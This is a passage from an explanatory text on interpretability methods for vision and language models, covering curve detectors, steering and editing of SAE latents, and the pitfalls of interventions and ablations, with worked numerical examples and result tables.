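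Synthetic images separated the effect of curves from that of the objects they appear with in photographs. Many of the photographs that activate unit 379 most are of clocks, but simple drawn curves raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Angles activated it when one side lined up with the preferred curve, and rounding the corner raised the activation further. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because tiny changes in angle or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations.

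Later work qualified two of the findings. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed gaps between the preferred angles of the ten units, and partly explained them by units that detect two curves at once. With SAEs, Gorton found curve detectors in these gaps, so the full family is larger than the ten units. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* describes photographs in which one region excites unit 379 and another inhibits it. An activation near zero can therefore mean that a photograph has no curve or that it has two that cancel out, which may explain why some curves barely activated the unit.

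The hand-built copy is a demanding test because it requires a complete account of the mechanism. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report in *Curve Circuits* that the copy's units approximate the originals across a range of radii and angles. The mechanism may also be common, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a vision transformer in which colour-contrast latents combine into line detectors, which then combine into curve detectors, much as in GoogLeNet.

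Together, the seven tests are strong evidence of what activates GoogLeNet's curve detectors. The outgoing weights show one route by which these units could affect the network's classifications, but none of the tests is an ablation, which would remove the units and measure how much the classifications change.

### Steering a blank image

Steering can also produce an explanation of a feature. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used models that combine an image encoder with a language model, and trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the encoder. For each latent, they gave the model a plain white image, added the latent's direction at every position in the layer, and asked the model what it saw.

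They compared these explanations with the usual kind, which the same model wrote after looking at the five photographs that activated the latent most. A hybrid method gave the model both those photographs and the direction. An image generator then drew pictures from each explanation. The AUROC in the table is the chance that such a picture activates the latent more than a random photograph, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overlap measures how well the image region that fits the explanation matches the region where the latent is active.

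| Source of the explanation | Gemma 3, AUROC | Gemma 3, overlap | InternVL3, AUROC | InternVL3, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a white image | 0.675 | 0.211 | 0.655 | 0.220 |
| Top photographs with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.198 | 0.775 | 0.201 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.203 | 0.833 | 0.203 |

Steering alone was clearly worse than photographs on AUROC and slightly better on overlap, though photographs with their inactive parts hidden matched or beat it on overlap. Steering with random directions of the same length, or with the directions of other latents, did much worse, so the explanations do depend on the latent. The combined method gave the best explanations overall, and labels from photographs were more reliable when they resembled the label from steering.

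The white image has no background that could distort the model's description. For one latent, the top photographs led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents on which the two methods differed most in overlap. In 125 of them, steering described a background and the photographs with heatmaps led to a label about an animal. (The paper prints this as 47.7 percent for Gemma 3, but 125 of 300 is 41.7 percent.) Because they chose these latents for their disagreement, the figure can't be used to estimate how common the error is overall.

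The scores may also understate the value of steering, because they measure how well an explanation predicts what activates a latent, whereas steering shows what the rest of the model does when the latent is active. A latent's triggers and effects can differ, as with the Neuronpedia latent that responds to documentation links and predicts the section title that follows.

### Editing a latent and redrawing the image

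Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turn the edited activations back into an image. Their method, RecSAEI, starts from a photograph and scales one latent up or down in the patches where it is most active. If $h$ is a patch's activation vector, $z_k$ the latent's activation and $w_k$ its direction, the edited vector is

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k w_k$$

Setting γ = 1 leaves the latent's contribution unchanged, γ = 0 removes it, and γ = 3 triples it. Adding only the change in this contribution to the original activations avoids the SAE's reconstruction error. A separate decoder network then generates an image from the edited activations. For one latent, the bird photographs with the highest activations did not make clear whether the latent responded to pale tails, tail pose or flight. In the generated images, increasing the latent turned the tail feathers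 white.

To test whether such images help, Gu and colleagues chose 1,000 latents and five pairs of photographs for each. The encoder gave the two photographs in a pair similar overall representations, but the latent's activation differed strongly between them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the photograph in each pair that activated the latent more. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, for latents from the image model DINOv3 on two bird datasets, a car dataset and ImageNet.

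| Evidence shown | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top photographs | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top and low-activation photographs | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same, with redrawn images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Redrawn images raised scores in three of the four columns, and in all four with a second encoder, SigLIP 2. The gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points. With 5,000 pairs, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the consistency of the gains is stronger evidence than any single gain. Adding photographs with low activations took less computation and raised scores by 2 to 7 points in this table.

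The edits moved the chosen latent in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Gu and colleagues reached 87.0 percent for latents of the summary vector, which the encoder computes for the whole image, by steering a combination of patch latents. A redrawn image shows how the decoder renders the change, not how a classifier would respond to it, so it is better evidence of what a latent means than of how it is used.

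### The matching test for a map

If a t-SNE map shows two groups, the corresponding test is to move activations from one group towards the other and check whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. The direction of the move is the difference between the groups' average activations in the layer, not between their positions on the map.

In the small table, this direction is the axis (2, 0, −3) that separated the two animals from the car and the teapot. Subtracting it from the cat's activations, (4, 0, 0), gives (2, 0, 3). If the "car" score is A + 2C, it rises from 4 to 8, while a change of the same length (about 3.6) along unit B leaves it at 4. The network in this example therefore uses the difference between the groups.

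Changing the activations can also show that the network doesn't use a distinction visible in a t-SNE map. For the SVHN map with separate islands for dark and light digits, one could move the activations of dark eights towards those of light eights. If the network still classifies them as eights, the islands may be real, but its answer doesn't depend on the difference between them. If the answer does change, lightness may not be the cause, because the average activations of the two groups also differ in everything that tends to accompany lightness. For example, if most light digits came from photographs taken at night, the shift would change the representation of night as well.

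A straight line between two averages may also pass through activations that no real input produces. Suppose a layer represents the months as points on a circle, with January at (1, 0) and July at (−1, 0). The midpoint of the straight line is (0, 0), which represents no month, whereas a path around the circle can pass through April. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along a straight line with steering along a curved surface fitted to the activations.

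### When an intervention misleads

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including shifts along an average difference, push activations from their natural range by more than the natural variation between samples. Even copying one coordinate from one real activation into another can give a result outside the natural range. If a class fills a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

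Such a change is harmless if it does not affect the later layers, but it can also activate units that real inputs never activate. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(x + y − 1.5). Within the disc, x + y never exceeds about 1.41, so the unit outputs zero for every natural activation. At (1, 1) it outputs 0.5. If that output moves the answer in the direction the researcher predicted, the experiment will seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses on real inputs. Grant and colleagues built small examples of this and suggest training the interventions to stay close to natural activations. A simpler precaution is to keep changes within the region of activations that real inputs produce and check that the effect appears there.

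Ablation can also make a unit look less important than it is, because other units may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated an attention layer in the middle of a language model, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score for the predicted token. At that rate, ablating a component that contributes 10 points would lower the score by only 3.

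Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is present before anyone removes anything. They studied one or two neurons in each of four language models that carry over half of the models' ability to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner. They treated any change to a neuron as a dose λ, where 1 is its normal activation and −1 is its activation for the partner:

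$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here v is the new activation, m is the midpoint of the two normal activations, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original. If a neuron's activation is 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, m is 4 and Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to 4 gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between true and false. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which goes past the false statement's value. Ablating to zero and ablating to the average are therefore different experiments, and either may be stronger or weaker than the researcher intended.

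Ahmad and colleagues then measured how the contributions of later neurons and directions changed with the dose. For 68 of 81, the contribution had a reliable slope, and in 52 of these it opposed the neuron under study. These 52 already counteracted that neuron in the unaltered model, so removing it weakened their opposition, which looks like repair. The relationship was linear only between doses of −1 and 1. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 because their weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, so the share may differ elsewhere. Measuring the output at several doses within that range shows whether an effect grows steadily, which a single ablation can't show.
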